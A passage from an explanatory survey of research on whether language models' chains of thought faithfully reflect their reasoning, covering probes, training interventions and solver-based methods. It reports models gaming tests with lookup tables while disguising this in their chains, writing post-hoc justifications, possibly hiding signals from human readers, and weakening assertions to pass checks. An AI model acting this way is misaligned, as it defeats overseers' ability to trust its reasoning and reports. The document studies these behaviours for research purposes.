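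The argument about computation is stronger, but it depends on the task. Llama 3.1 8B almost certainly can't add 15 numbers while reading them, so it needs to write a running total. But it usually didn't need its chain for the science questions in ARC-Challenge and ARC-Easy. When Wang and colleagues replaced the chains with filler dots and left the questions in place, only 13.6% of its answers changed on ARC-Challenge and 4.2% on the easier ARC-Easy. A Markovian model's good score on ARC-Challenge could therefore come from writing down an answer it already had.

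Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for such early answers inside five models with between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters, in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*. They trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a network's activations, the numbers it computes at each position in the text. Just before a model began its chain, the probes could usually predict its final yes-or-no answer. In 14 of the 20 pairs of model and task, a probe ranked a random "yes" case above a random "no" case more than 90% of the time. The exceptions included all five models on logical deduction (69% to 88%), the task where a chain improved accuracy most.

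Cox and colleagues then shifted the activations in the direction the probes had found, and many answers flipped. The chains often contained made-up reasons for the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Because the researchers applied the shift throughout the chain and the answer, the flips don't prove that an early decision determined the result. An early answer also isn't always final. On a task about anachronisms, where the models barely needed a chain, more than half of their answers changed when the researchers replaced the chain with a misleading one.

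Similar signs appear when models use tools. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could predict whether a reasoning model would call a tool, sometimes before it had written any reasoning. When they changed the model's choice by altering its activations, the chain often justified the new choice.

Larger reasoning models show a sharper contrast between easy and hard questions. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B with probes, and also interrupted the chains to ask for an immediate answer. On MMLU, both methods revealed the final answer long before another model could predict it from the chain. On the harder science questions of GPQA-Diamond, the answer emerged more gradually, and for DeepSeek-R1 it emerged at nearly the same rate inside the model as in the text.

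Probes can mislead. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested them just before a model named a wrong candidate in a logic puzzle. One probe identified the candidate the model was about to name 96.6% of the time, but a probe for the eventual answer was right only 22.1% of the time, close to chance. A probe that seems to detect a decision may therefore be detecting the next word instead. But when Han and colleagues tested a reasoning model on MMLU, probes decoded the final answer more easily than the next candidate. The warning also applies less to Boppana and colleagues' interruptions, which do not rely on a probe.

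These studies suggest that a model writing its chain to justify an answer it has already chosen is a realistic worry for easy questions and a smaller one for problems that need several dependent steps. Removing the question before the answering step does not change this, because the model that writes the chain has already read it.

### Information hidden in the wording

A chain can also carry information that a human reader misses, as rationales did when selectors used them to signal a label to a predictor. Markovian training rewards a chain only for how well the model predicts the answer from it, so a private signal could receive as much reward as a clear calculation. The writer and the reader also learn together, as the selectors and predictors did when they developed their codes.

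Viteri and colleagues reply that the penalty discourages idiosyncratic text and that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, tends to find ordinary language first. They also cite the transfer results, because a model as weak as GPT-2 should not be able to read a sophisticated code.

The transfer results are good evidence that the chains did not depend on a private code to convey the answer, but weaker evidence about the reasoning. The frog chain ends with the statement that the largest frog weighs 108 more pounds than the smallest, and the addition chain includes "The answer is 761". GPT-2 could copy these answers without following any of the steps. The results are also averages, which could hide a signal in a small share of the chains or an extra signal alongside plain text.

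Letting the model state the answer openly removes one reason to develop a code, since a code wouldn't increase its reward. That could change if other training punished the model for openly stating certain things. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, found that models learn to pass a hidden message in ordinary text fairly easily, but find it much harder to learn to reason in hidden form. Nobody has yet observed such hidden reasoning in a production model. A bottleneck is more exposed to hidden messages than to hidden reasoning, because a writer that has already settled on an answer only has to pass it on.

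Whether people learn anything true from the chains is still an open question. Viteri and colleagues used other models as readers and left studies with people for later.

### Weakening the shortcut only during training

Jia and colleagues take a less drastic approach. When in use, the model still sees the question, but training discourages it from going directly from the question to the answer. They start from ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several responses to a prompt, a program scores each one, and an update makes the better responses more likely. They change only how the update is calculated from the responses and scores.

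Jia and colleagues tried four interventions. Two act on attention, where the weight that position i in the text gives to an earlier position j depends on a score z_ij.

The update mask sets z_ij to −∞ whenever i is in the answer and j is in the prompt, which makes the weight zero. During the update, the model therefore has to predict the answer without looking directly at the prompt. This creates a mismatch, because the model could see the prompt when it wrote the response.

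The gradient mask avoids the mismatch. It replaces each score with

sg(G_ij z_ij) + (1 − G_ij) z_ij,

where G_ij is 1 for links from the answer to the prompt and 0 for all others. The function sg, short for stop-gradient, leaves a number unchanged but prevents learning through it. The model computes its predictions as usual, but the update can't strengthen the direct links.

CoT Gradient limits which positions in the text can teach the model anything. A layer of the network normally computes Y = XW + b, where X has one row for each position, W holds the layer's weights and b is a constant. CoT Gradient computes

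Y = (X⊙m)W + (X⊙(1−m)) sg(W) + b,

where m is 1 at positions in the chain and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies each row by its value of m. The result is the same as before, but W now learns only from the chain's positions.

During training, FACT (Faithfulness-Adversarial CoT Training) adds a small disturbance to the network's internal representation of the prompt, chosen to increase the training loss, and then calculates the update. This puts pressure on the model to rely less on details of the prompt when it answers.

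### Visible shortcuts

The first experiment used multiplication and division problems with a hint that a Stanford professor had guessed a certain answer. The hint was correct 75% of the time, and the reward depended only on the final answer. With ordinary training, Gemma 3 1B increasingly followed wrong hints and rarely mentioned them. Its accuracy levelled off at about 75%, the score it could get by always copying the hint.

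All four interventions made the hinted value appear in the chain much more often. This measure is imperfect because a correct calculation also contains that value whenever the hint is right. Jia and colleagues therefore changed the value in either the prompt or the chain and compared the effects on the model's answer. Ordinary training made the prompt increasingly dominant. With CoT Gradient and the two masks, the chain had about as much influence as the prompt or more, while FACT improved on ordinary training less consistently. CoT Gradient also produced far more correct answers when the hint was wrong, so here it reduced the model's reliance on the hint in addition to making that reliance visible.

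In the second experiment, Gemma 3 4B had to repair faulty programs and earned a reward for passing tests it could see. It could cheat by writing a lookup table, a list of the visible test inputs with their expected outputs. With every method, the models scored nearly perfectly on the visible tests but passed only about 32% of the hidden ones, and lookup tables became more common.

The difference was in how often the model disclosed the lookup table in its reasoning chain. After ordinary training it almost never did, and the gradient mask did no better. CoT Gradient, the update mask and FACT made disclosure much more common, and CoT Gradient was the most stable. The results were similar for the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3.

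One of the faulty programs was supposed to check whether a grid contained a smaller pattern, and the prompt told the models not to use a lookup table. All four models in this example used one anyway. The model with ordinary training discussed missing error handling and comparing parts of the grid in its chain. The other three included the lookup table in their chains, although they introduced it as "a corrected version" of the program. An overseer reading those three chains could spot the cheating, even though the models did not admit to it. The overseer could also have found the lookup table in the final program, so the result matters mainly as evidence that the chain can reflect a strategy the model would otherwise leave out.

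The third experiment tested whether the effect carries over to unfamiliar hints. Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on DAPO-Math problems without hints, then added wrong hints to 1,000 new problems. They compared only ordinary training and CoT Gradient, because the two masks need memory that grows with the square of the text's length, which made them impractical at this scale.

CoT Gradient did not lower accuracy on problems without hints, and the model trained with it followed wrong hints about as often as the ordinary model did. But the ordinary model's chains revealed less about the hints as training went on. With CoT Gradient, the hint's value appeared in about 90% of the chains that led to a hinted answer, and the share that acknowledged the hint stayed stable.

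Jia and colleagues' own metrics also improved in all three experiments, but the gradient-based ones measure something close to what the interventions manipulate, so the change in what the chains disclosed is more convincing. The tests cover small models and obvious shortcuts, and Jia and colleagues warn that a more faithful chain does not fully guarantee safety.

The main limitation is that the restrictions apply only during training updates. When someone uses the trained model, its answer can again draw directly on the prompt. Training makes the model more likely to answer from the chain, but doesn't prevent it from bypassing the chain when given an unusual prompt. On DAPO-Math, hints can still lead the model to a wrong answer.

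### Blocking the direct path in use

Wang and colleagues' method, CASE, blocks the answer's attention to the question when the model is in use as well. First, they fine-tune the model on four kinds of example: ordinary chains and answers, altered chains that lead to a different answer, misleading questions with the original chain and answer, and chains with no question. In the misleading questions, an MIT professor endorses a wrong option. After fine-tuning, the model writes its chain as usual, and a mask hides the question while it answers.

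To test for a shortcut, they kept each chain fixed and replaced the question. The table shows how often this changed Llama 3.1 8B's answer on ARC-Challenge.

| Version | Answer changed with the question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.4% | 86.2% |
| Fine-tuning only | 18.8% | 88.8% |
| Mask only | 2.8% | 84.4% |
| Fine-tuning and mask | 0.8% | 86.8% |

Fine-tuning alone left more than half of the effect, while the mask nearly eliminated it. Fine-tuning mainly helped the model answer accurately with the mask applied. Wang and colleagues also report that replacing the chain with filler changed 62.4% of the answers under the full method. That figure is weaker evidence, because a model that sees neither the question nor a chain has little information to use, and random guessing among four options would change 75% of the answers.

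The mask guarantees less than removing the question's text does. The model computed its activations for each word of the chain while it could still see the question, and the answer draws on those activations as well as on the words. Two chains with the same words, one written with a professor's note in the question and one without, could lead to different answers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the activations still contain information from the question, but they count it as part of the chain's influence. An overseer sees only the words, so for them this is still a shortcut from the question to the answer.

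They also tried deleting the question and answering from the text of the chain, as Markovian training does. Accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell slightly, from 86.8% to 85.6%, and replacing the question changed 18.0% of the answers, up from 0.8%. The second result is puzzling, because replacing a question that the model isn't given can't affect its answer. The changes may have come from the answer options or from randomness in the model's output.

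On true-or-false questions, Wang and colleagues could not hide the whole question without losing accuracy, because the model needed to know which statement it was judging. They hid 80% of the question's tokens instead, so the answer could still depend directly on the other 20%.

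## How does a deterministic solver tie the answer to the chain?

Every method so far leaves the answer to a language model, which can misread its chain or ignore it. *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. John has 13 Lego sets and sells some for $15 each. He buys eight video games for $20 each and has $5 left. How many sets does he still have? The answer is 2, because he needed $165, the price of 11 sets. The model wrote a chain that ended with a total of $200 and then answered 0, a number that appears nowhere in the chain.

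Lyu and colleagues' method, Faithful CoT, has two stages:

1. **Translation.** A language model reads the question, with a few worked examples in its prompt, and writes a chain that alternates between comments in ordinary language and statements in a formal language such as Python.
2. **Problem solving.** A solver executes the formal statements and returns the answer. The model takes no part in this stage.

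For mathematical problems, each comment contains a subquestion, a list of the earlier subquestions it depends on, and its support. The support can be a phrase from the question or an outside fact, such as the number of days in a week.

### A worked example

In one problem, Rob takes 2 hours to shingle a house, and Royce takes 40 minutes more than double Rob's time. How many minutes does Royce take? The model translated this into the following program (with the comments shortened here):

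```python
# 1. Rob's time in minutes (independent; support: "Rob takes 2 hours")
minutes_rob = 2 * 60
# 2. Royce's time in minutes (depends on 1; support: "40 minutes more than double")
minutes_royce = minutes_rob * 2 + 40
# 3. Final answer (depends on 2)
answer = minutes_royce
```

The Python interpreter skips the lines that start with #. The first statement converts Rob's two hours into minutes and stores 120 as `minutes_rob`. The second doubles that to 240, adds 40, and stores 280 as `minutes_royce`. The third copies 280 into `answer`. The model only had to write down the relationships, not calculate 120 or 280.

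With an ordinary chain of thought, the same model wrote 2 × 2 + 40, which mixes hours with minutes, then turned this into 80 + 40 and answered 120. When Lyu and colleagues prompted it to split the problem into subquestions in prose, it wrote 2 × 2 + 40 again and answered 84. An interpreter would have correctly evaluated that expression as 44, but the answer would still be wrong. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes more generally that an interpreter executes a wrong program as faithfully as a right one.

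### Other languages and solvers

Faithful CoT uses Datalog, a language for facts and rules, for some general-knowledge questions. To decide whether an apple would sink in water, the model writes the two densities from memory as facts, 0.75 for the apple and 1 for water. It adds a rule that the answer is yes only if the apple is denser. The Datalog engine compares the numbers and returns no. The engine uses only the facts and rule it is given, so if a user insisted that apples sink and the model wrote 1.2 to agree with them, the engine would return yes.

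For household robots, the solver is a planner, a program that searches for a series of actions that reaches a goal. In one example, a user has spilled a Coke and asks the robot to throw it away and bring something to clean with. The model writes a goal in which the Coke is in the trash and a sponge is with the user. The planner then finds eight actions that achieve it, starting with finding the Coke and picking it up.

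Questions about family relations need only a small set of rules. In one story, Gabrielle has a daughter, Dorothy, who has a son, Vincent. The model writes down these two relations, and the solver combines them using the rule that a daughter's son is a grandson. For longer stories, the solver applies such rules repeatedly until it reaches the relation in question.

### Why the guarantee holds

Let C be the formal part of the chain and f the solver. The answer is then

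A = f(C).

All three of Jia and colleagues' conditions for a faithful chain follow from this equation. Each C has only one possible answer, so H(A|C) = 0 and the chain is sufficient. The prompt then has no uncertainty left to reduce, so I(P;A|C) = 0 and the chain is also complete. A professor's guess in the prompt can affect the answer only by changing the code, for example by turning `+ 40` into `- 40`.

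Necessity holds because the solver computes the answer from the code. Changing 40 to 50, for instance, changes the answer to 290. Some edits have no effect, such as a change to a line whose result the program never uses, but a reader can identify those lines from the rules of Python. Prose chains have no such rules, which is why Basu and Chakraborty's low deletion scores were hard to interpret.

This guarantee is stronger than the ones from methods in which a language model answers from its chain. Markovian training lowers H(A|C) but doesn't bring it to zero, and CASE still lets information reach the answer through the network's activations. An interpreter receives only the program's text. It also doesn't learn, so it can't develop a private code with the model that writes the chain.

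The argument assumes that f is fixed. If a program draws random numbers, checks today's date or looks something up online, the same code can return different answers. The argument also covers only one chain at a time. In some experiments, Lyu and colleagues sampled 40 chains per question, ran them all and took the most common answer. Each program fully explained its own result, but the final answer depended on all 40.

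As in Markovian training, a model that had already reached an answer could write it down. The line `answer = 280` meets all three conditions but contains no reasoning. Lyu and colleagues claim faithfulness only for the problem-solving stage and describe translation as opaque.

### Comments and names

The guarantee doesn't cover the comments, although a reader who can't program may rely on them entirely. In the shingling program, the second comment could correctly quote "40 minutes more than double" while the code below it subtracted 40. The interpreter would return 200, and the comment would still look right. Variable names can mislead in the same way, since `minutes_rob` could hold a number of hours.

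Lyu and colleagues did not make the comments match the code in their main experiments. In a separate test on five sets of mathematical problems, they accepted only chains that followed three rules:

- The dependencies between subquestions must not form a loop.
- The code for a subquestion may use only the earlier results that its comment lists.
- The code must use all of those results.

Enforcing all three rules lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 5.9 percentage points. The rules check only which results a line uses, so a line that subtracted 40 instead of adding it would still pass.

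The interpreter ignores comments and variable names, but the model reads them while it writes the rest of the program, so they can affect the code. *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) measured this effect with a similar system that translates questions into Python. The system solved 71.8% of mathematical word problems when its worked examples used meaningful names such as `bagel_cost`, and 59.0% when they used single letters. Adding comments to explain the letters raised the figure to 69.0%.

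Sometimes the model puts its reasoning in the comments instead of the code. In *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) noticed this when they gave a model instructions but no worked examples. They made the # sign slightly less likely in the model's output, which greatly improved its performance.

### Results with Codex

Lyu and colleagues ran their main experiments on Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code. OpenAI discontinued Codex in March 2023, so most researchers can no longer repeat the experiments, and the results are mainly of historical interest. The table gives accuracy when the model always chose the most likely next token.

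| Task | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Faithful CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school word problems (GSM8K) | 19.6% | 63.3% | 72.3% |
| Algebra with answer options (AQuA) | 31.5% | 42.1% | 47.2% |
| Plans for a household robot (SayCan) | 82.5% | 86.4% | 89.3% |
| Working out dates (Date Understanding) | 51.3% | 59.9% | 81.6% |
| Family relations (CLUTRR) | 42.0% | 48.5% | 58.9% |
| General-knowledge questions (StrategyQA) | 63.9% | 72.5% | 63.0% |

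Faithful CoT beat chain-of-thought prompting on nine of the ten datasets that Lyu and colleagues used, but the solver does not explain all of the improvement. On Date Understanding, splitting the question into subquestions in prose already raised accuracy to 76.6%. The gain on GSM8K also shrank from 9 points to 2 when both methods took the most common answer from 40 samples.

The exception was StrategyQA, where Faithful CoT scored slightly below even direct answers. Lyu and colleagues examined the questions that only chain of thought had answered correctly. In 29% of them, Faithful CoT's program contained a syntax error, probably because Codex had seen little Datalog in training. Writing Datalog also seemed to make the comments worse, and in 17% the subquestions were irrelevant. StrategyQA questions are hard mainly because they require the right facts, which a solver can't supply.

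GPT-4, a stronger model, left less room for improvement. In Lyu and colleagues' tests, Faithful CoT with GPT-4 scored 95.0% on GSM8K, compared with 64.9% for a chain of thought. But OpenAI had reported 92.0% for GPT-4 on the same problems, so the true advantage was probably closer to 3 points than to the 30 measured in those tests.

### What happens without the solver

To measure how much the solver contributed, Lyu and colleagues had Codex write the same kind of chain and then predict the answer without the solver. Accuracy fell from 72.3% to 21.5% on GSM8K, from 81.6% to 57.9% on Date Understanding, and from 58.9% to 40.9% on CLUTRR. Gao and colleagues ran a similar test with PAL on GSM8K, and the score fell from 72.0% to 23.2%.

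Without an interpreter, a chain of code scored far lower than a chain of prose, which scored 63.3%. This is probably because a prose chain states its intermediate results, so the model can read them back. The expression `minutes_rob * 2 + 40` contains no result, and a model that has to predict the output of a whole program must do all the arithmetic at once.

These figures are also evidence about post hoc reasoning. Codex could answer only about a fifth of the GSM8K problems directly, so for most of the problems it solved with Faithful CoT, it can't have written the program to fit an answer it already had. But on SayCan it did as well without the planner (90.3%) as with it (89.3%), so it could often have known the plan before it wrote the goal. This evidence doesn't apply to newer models, which can solve much harder problems than those in GSM8K without written working.

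The comments mattered less than the solver on most tasks. Removing them changed accuracy by less than 2 points on GSM8K, Date Understanding and SayCan, but on CLUTRR accuracy dropped from 58.9% to 9.3%. Lyu and colleagues had invented the notation for family relations, so Codex could not have learned it in training, and the comments may have helped it work out what to write.

### Programs that calculate the answer

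PAL and Program of Thoughts appeared at about the same time as Faithful CoT. Both have a model write Python that an interpreter executes, and their developers mainly wanted to improve accuracy. With Codex, PAL solved 72.0% of GSM8K problems, against 65.6% for a chain of thought, and Program of Thoughts solved 71.6%, against 63.1%. When Lyu and colleagues removed the comments from Faithful CoT to imitate these two systems, the results were within 2 points of the full version on six of ten datasets.

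PAL's advantage over chain of thought is largest when the arithmetic is hard. Gao and colleagues replaced one number in each GSM8K question with a random integer of up to seven digits. PAL still solved 61.2% of the questions, while chain of thought fell to 23.1%. In 16 of 25 cases they inspected, the model wrote nearly the same steps for the large number as for the original, so it had probably understood the problem but failed at the arithmetic.

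Chen and colleagues saw a similar effect in FinQA, a set of questions about company finances that often involve numbers in the millions. Program of Thoughts scored 64.5% on it, compared with 40.4% for chain of thought. Programs also help with repeated steps. A model that gets each addition right 90% of the time has about a 0.5% chance (0.9⁵⁰) of getting 50 in a row right, while a Python loop can do all 50 in a few lines.

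Attaching a calculator to an ordinary chain doesn't tie the answer to the chain in the same way, because the chain's structure is unchanged and the model can still ignore the corrected result when it answers. When Chen and colleagues used a calculator to correct the equations in Codex's prose chains, accuracy on GSM8K rose only from 63.1% to 65.4%. They attribute the small gain to the rigid way the calculator had to pick equations out of the text.

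Program of Thoughts gives up part of the guarantee on AQuA, which is multiple choice. In one question, the program calculates that two trains will meet after 2.05 hours. The trains set off at 11 a.m. and the options are clock times, so the system gives the result back to the model along with the question, and the model has to convert it to 1:03 p.m. and choose an option. Because the model makes that choice, the final answer is no longer f(C), and a professor's note in the question could affect it directly, as it could in the last step of factored decomposition.

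### Descriptions that leave the steps to the solver

A Python program has to list the calculations in a workable order. Suppose the shingling problem gave Royce's time and asked for Rob's. To write the program, the model would have to work out that it must subtract 40 and then halve the result. Alternatively, it could state that Royce's time equals twice Rob's plus 40 and that Royce's time is 280, and have a solver find Rob's time. This style is called declarative, because the model states what is true and leaves the method to the solver.

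SatLM (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) applies this style to arithmetic and logic problems. The model writes a set of constraints, and an automated theorem prover finds an answer that satisfies them. SatLM outperformed systems that write ordinary programs by 23% on a difficult subset of grade-school problems. Constraints are often closer than procedures to the wording of a question, which makes them easier to write correctly.

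In LINC, by Olausson, Gu and colleagues (2023), the model translates each premise and the conclusion into first-order logic, a formal language that can express "all" and "some". A theorem prover then determines whether the conclusion is true, false or uncertain. An open model with 15.5 billion parameters using LINC scored 10 points higher than GPT-4 using a chain of thought on ProofWriter, which has the same kind of artificial puzzles that Creswell and Shanahan used to test Selection-Inference. GPT-4 did much better with LINC than with a chain of thought on ProofWriter, but only about as well on FOLIO, whose problems experts wrote in more natural language.

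*LOGIC-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) matches the solver to the type of problem. Pyke, a logic programming engine, applies rules to known facts, and Prover9 handles first-order logic. A constraint solver handles ordering problems, such as five books on a shelf where the blue one is to the right of the yellow one, and Z3 handles the more complex puzzles from the Law School Admission Test. If the solver returns an error message, the model can use it to revise the translation.

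The table shows Logic-LM's accuracy with GPT-4, without revisions. The last column gives the share of problems for which the solver could execute the model's translation.

| Problems | Chain of thought | Logic-LM | Translations that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial deduction (PrOntoQA) | 98.8% | 83.2% | 100% |
| Artificial deduction (ProofWriter) | 68.1% | 79.7% | 99.0% |
| First-order logic (FOLIO) | 70.6% | 78.9% | 79.9% |
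| Ordering objects (LogicalDeduction) | 75.3% | 87.6% | 100% |
| Law school admission puzzles (AR-LSAT) | 35.1% | 43.0% | 32.6% |

With GPT-4, Logic-LM averaged 74.5% over the five sets and the chain of thought 69.6%. With GPT-3.5 the gap was wider, at 61.1% to 52.0%. On ProofWriter, Logic-LM's lead grew with the number of inference steps, from 7.1% on questions that needed none to 39.4% on those that needed up to five. On PrOntoQA, however, GPT-4 scored higher without the solver. Every translation ran, so the lost accuracy must have come from translations that were valid but wrong.

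When a translation doesn't run, Logic-LM uses an ordinary chain of thought instead, and the guarantee doesn't cover those answers. On the law school puzzles this happened about two-thirds of the time. The solver was right on 60.0% of the translations that ran, or 19.6% of all the puzzles. Logic-LM answered 43.0% of the puzzles correctly overall, so more than half of its correct answers came from the fallback. A user who needs the guarantee would have to count the failed translations as unanswered, and the system would score well below the plain chain of thought.

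Logic-LM can also use a language model after the solver has finished. For some problems, fixed rules convert the solver's output into an answer, for example by mapping "entailment" to "true". For others, a language model may have to interpret output such as "convertible: 1, tractor: 2, minivan: 3" and pick the option in which the convertible is the oldest. This is usually easy, but it is another step where the answer is not a fixed function of the chain.

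With a declarative chain, the explanation is still faithful in that the answer depends only on C, but C describes the problem, and the solver finds the steps to the answer. For instance, the household robot's goal doesn't mention any of the eight actions. If several plans would achieve it, the planner's search procedure determines which one the robot carries out. A reader can check the premises but would need a record from the solver to follow the inferences.

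### From short programs to whole scripts

Newer systems have the model write longer and more carefully checked programs. Bagheri Nezhad, Li and Agrawal (2025) tested one such system, *SymCode*, on competition mathematics. The model's entire visible output is a Python script that uses SymPy, a library for exact algebra. SymPy can solve equations and simplify expressions, and it stores √2 as √2 instead of 1.414…, so rounding errors can't build up. The prompt requires the model to declare what kind of number each unknown is, explain each step in a comment, and verify the solution before printing it.

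The verification uses assertions, which stop the program if a condition is false. They catch an error only if the model writes a condition that the error violates. In the shingling problem, `assert minutes_royce > minutes_rob` would let the wrong answer of 200 minutes through, since 200 is more than 120. An assertion that Royce's time minus twice Rob's equals 40 would catch it.

A second version, SymCode+, sends any error message back to the model and asks for a corrected script, usually up to two or three times. The last script still fully determines the final answer. But a model can get past a failed assertion by weakening it instead of correcting the mathematics, and the last script alone wouldn't show this.

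The next table compares SymCode+ with a chain of thought. In each cell, the first figure is for the chain of thought and the second for SymCode+.

| Model | MATH-500 (school competitions) | OlympiadBench | AIME 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 90B | 61.2% → 68.8% | 34.4% → 36.8% | 20.0% → 31.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 93.4% → 91.4% | 63.2% → 80.0% | 51.6% → 65.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 88.4% → 93.2% | 22.4% → 38.4% | 11.6% → 21.6% |

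The gains are mostly larger on the two harder tests, though AIME has only 60 problems, so GPT-5-nano's improvement there amounts to eight more correct answers. Some of the baselines look too low. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues measured 51.9% for GPT-OSS 20B on a hard subset of a 2024 competition, which is hard to reconcile with its baseline of 11.6% on the whole of AIME. The set-up may have lowered the chain-of-thought scores, in which case the script helps less than the table suggests.

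A comparison within SymCode is less exposed to this problem. Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues removed one component after another and retested GPT-5-nano on AIME. Accuracy fell from 65.0% to 61.7% without the retries, to 58.5% without assertions as well, and to 48.3% when the model had to use ordinary numerical Python instead of SymPy. The last version did slightly worse than the chain of thought, so executing code was not enough to improve accuracy on these problems. The solver's ability to do algebra contributed the most.

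The kinds of mistakes changed too. Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues sorted GPT-5-nano's errors on AIME by hand. With tree of thoughts, a prose method that explores several lines of reasoning, 41.4% were arithmetic mistakes and 34.5% were faulty logic. With SymCode, 56.2% came from misinterpreting the problem and 31.3% from using SymPy incorrectly, so most of the remaining errors arose in translating problems into code. SymCode also works poorly on proofs by induction or contradiction, and on combinatorial arguments that are hard to express in SymPy.

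Other recent systems add steps around the program. *RM-PoT* (2025) builds on Program of Thoughts and has the model reformulate a mathematical problem before solving it with Python, which gives the model another chance to change the problem before the interpreter runs. Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues also describe rStar-Math (2025), which trains small models to solve problems using code and a search over possible steps. A second model scores those steps and so influences which chain the system selects.

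The claim that the script is the reasoning is harder to defend for reasoning models. GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS 20B, two of the three models in the SymCode experiments, write a separate chain before their visible output. They can partly or fully solve the problem there, then write a script that reaches the same result. The script still determines the answer, but the earlier chain that shaped it is an ordinary one, and no solver ties that chain to the script or the answer.

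## What can go wrong in translating a question into formal language?

A solver derives its answer from the formal description alone, so it can't detect that the description differs from the user's question. If T stands for the model's translation of the prompt P, the whole process is

A = f(T(P)).

The solver f follows fixed rules, but the translator T is a language model with the full prompt in its context, and Lyu and colleagues themselves call the translation stage opaque. The solver's guarantee covers only what happens after translation.

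### Code that does not run

The most visible failure is code that the solver rejects. In one translation that Pan and colleagues examined, GPT-4 wrote `Rating(subway, y) ∧ y > 9` without specifying whether y meant some number or every number. A model may also use one name in two incompatible ways. In `Summer(July4)`, summer is a property of a date, while in `Loves(Alex, Summer)` it is a thing that Alex loves, and a theorem prover won't accept both.

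*LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) found syntax errors in 38% of translations by StarCoder+, the smallest model it tested, 24% of those by GPT-3.5 and 13% of those by GPT-4. Syntax errors were also the most common fault among Faithful CoT's failures on StrategyQA.

Weaker models may rarely produce usable code. In *FLARE*, Arakelyan, Minervini and colleagues (2024) ran Faithful CoT with Llama 3.1 8B, and it scored 0% on six of nine question sets. They think the model couldn't keep to the format the method requires.

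Code that fails is easy to notice. It misleads a user only if the system answers anyway by another method, as Logic-LM does when it falls back on a chain of thought.

### Code that runs but misstates the question

In an ordering problem, GPT-4 translated "below" as "above" and wrote the reversed constraint `Dan > Eve`. The solver could not detect the error, so it searched for an order that satisfied this constraint.

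A translation can also lose information through its choice of symbols. One FOLIO problem described Heinrich Schmidt as a Nazi German politician, and GPT-4 turned the whole description into a single property, `NaziGermanPolitician`. The theorem prover then couldn't determine whether Schmidt was German, because nothing connected that property to `German`.

*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) lists the ways a formula can mistranslate a sentence. The next table applies four of them to "All birds fly", whose correct translation is ∀x (Bird(x) → Flies(x)). The symbol ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is".

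| Error | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong direction | ∀x (Flies(x) → Bird(x)) | Everything that flies is a bird |
| Wrong connective | ∀x (Bird(x) ∧ Flies(x)) | Everything is a bird and flies |
| Wrong quantifier | ∃x (Bird(x) ∧ Flies(x)) | At least one bird flies |
| Dropped condition | ∀x Flies(x) | Everything flies |

All four formulas are valid logic, so none would cause an error message.

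Logic-LM's results give a rough idea of how often this happens. Among GPT-4's translations that ran, 12.4% of those for the ordering problems and 19.6% of those for FOLIO led to a wrong answer. The FOLIO figure may be partly due to faulty problems, since Olausson and colleagues found errors in 22 of the 204 problems in its validation set. The rates could also be too low, because a wrong translation can still produce the right answer when there are only three options.

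### Missing and false background facts

A translation can omit facts that the question leaves unstated but any reader would supply. In one FOLIO problem, a person who reads a book gains knowledge, and Harry read *Walden*. A reader concludes that Harry gained knowledge, but the theorem prover returned "uncertain" because the translation never stated that Harry is a person.

Omissions like this help explain why LINC's errors differ from those of a chain of thought. With GPT-4 on FOLIO, the two methods were about equally accurate, at 72.5% for LINC and 75.3% for the chain of thought, but LINC answered "uncertain" 57% of the time and the chain of thought 41%. When LINC answered true or false, it was right 93% of the time, compared with 81% for the chain of thought. But it correctly identified only 60% of the statements that were true or false, compared with 75%. Olausson and colleagues explain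 that the translations often lost information but rarely added anything false, so the prover more often lacked a premise than used a wrong one.

The chain of thought failed in other ways. In one case, GPT-4 wrote that there was no evidence that platypuses are reptiles, but answered "false" instead of "uncertain". A theorem prover can't give an answer that contradicts its derivation.

A model is more likely to introduce false background facts when it has to supply the premises from memory. Lyu and colleagues attribute 10% of the StrategyQA failures they analysed to wrongly recalled facts and another 10% to invalid reasoning from the facts.

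A chain can have the same faults even when its answer is correct. Lyu and colleagues took 100 chains that had led to the right answer from each of four kinds of task, and asked reviewers whether the chains themselves were correct. The reviewers approved 92% of the chains for mathematical problems but only 66.7% of those for StrategyQA, though the second figure comes from only about 33 chains. In one StrategyQA example, the model correctly answered yes when asked whether Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's success, but its chain stated that Pakistan includes Afghanistan and India. On yes-or-no questions, a chain based on false facts has a good chance of reaching the right answer by luck.

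### Programs that encode an answer already chosen

In *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026) measured how often reasoning models solve a problem before they write the program, and how often the program then reuses that solution. They gave three open reasoning models problems about scheduling meetings, planning visits to friends, logic puzzles and stacking blocks, and instructed them to leave the solving to the program. In 85% of 2,000 attempts, the models still tried out or ruled out possible values in their reasoning chains, and 77% of the chains contained a complete answer.

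Most programs didn't use that answer. The next table sorts the 1,791 programs that ran and illustrates them with a small problem. Ann, Bob and Cy must sit in chairs 1 to 3. Ann must be to the left of Bob, and Cy can't be in chair 1. Suppose the chain has already reached the order Ann, Bob, Cy.

| What the program does | In the seating problem | Programs | Correct when the chain's answer was wrong |
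|---|---|---|---|
| Prints the chain's answer | Prints "Ann, Bob, Cy" | 47 | 0 of 19 |
| Fixes part of the answer and computes the rest | Puts Ann in chair 1 and searches for the other two | 88 | 1 of 13 |
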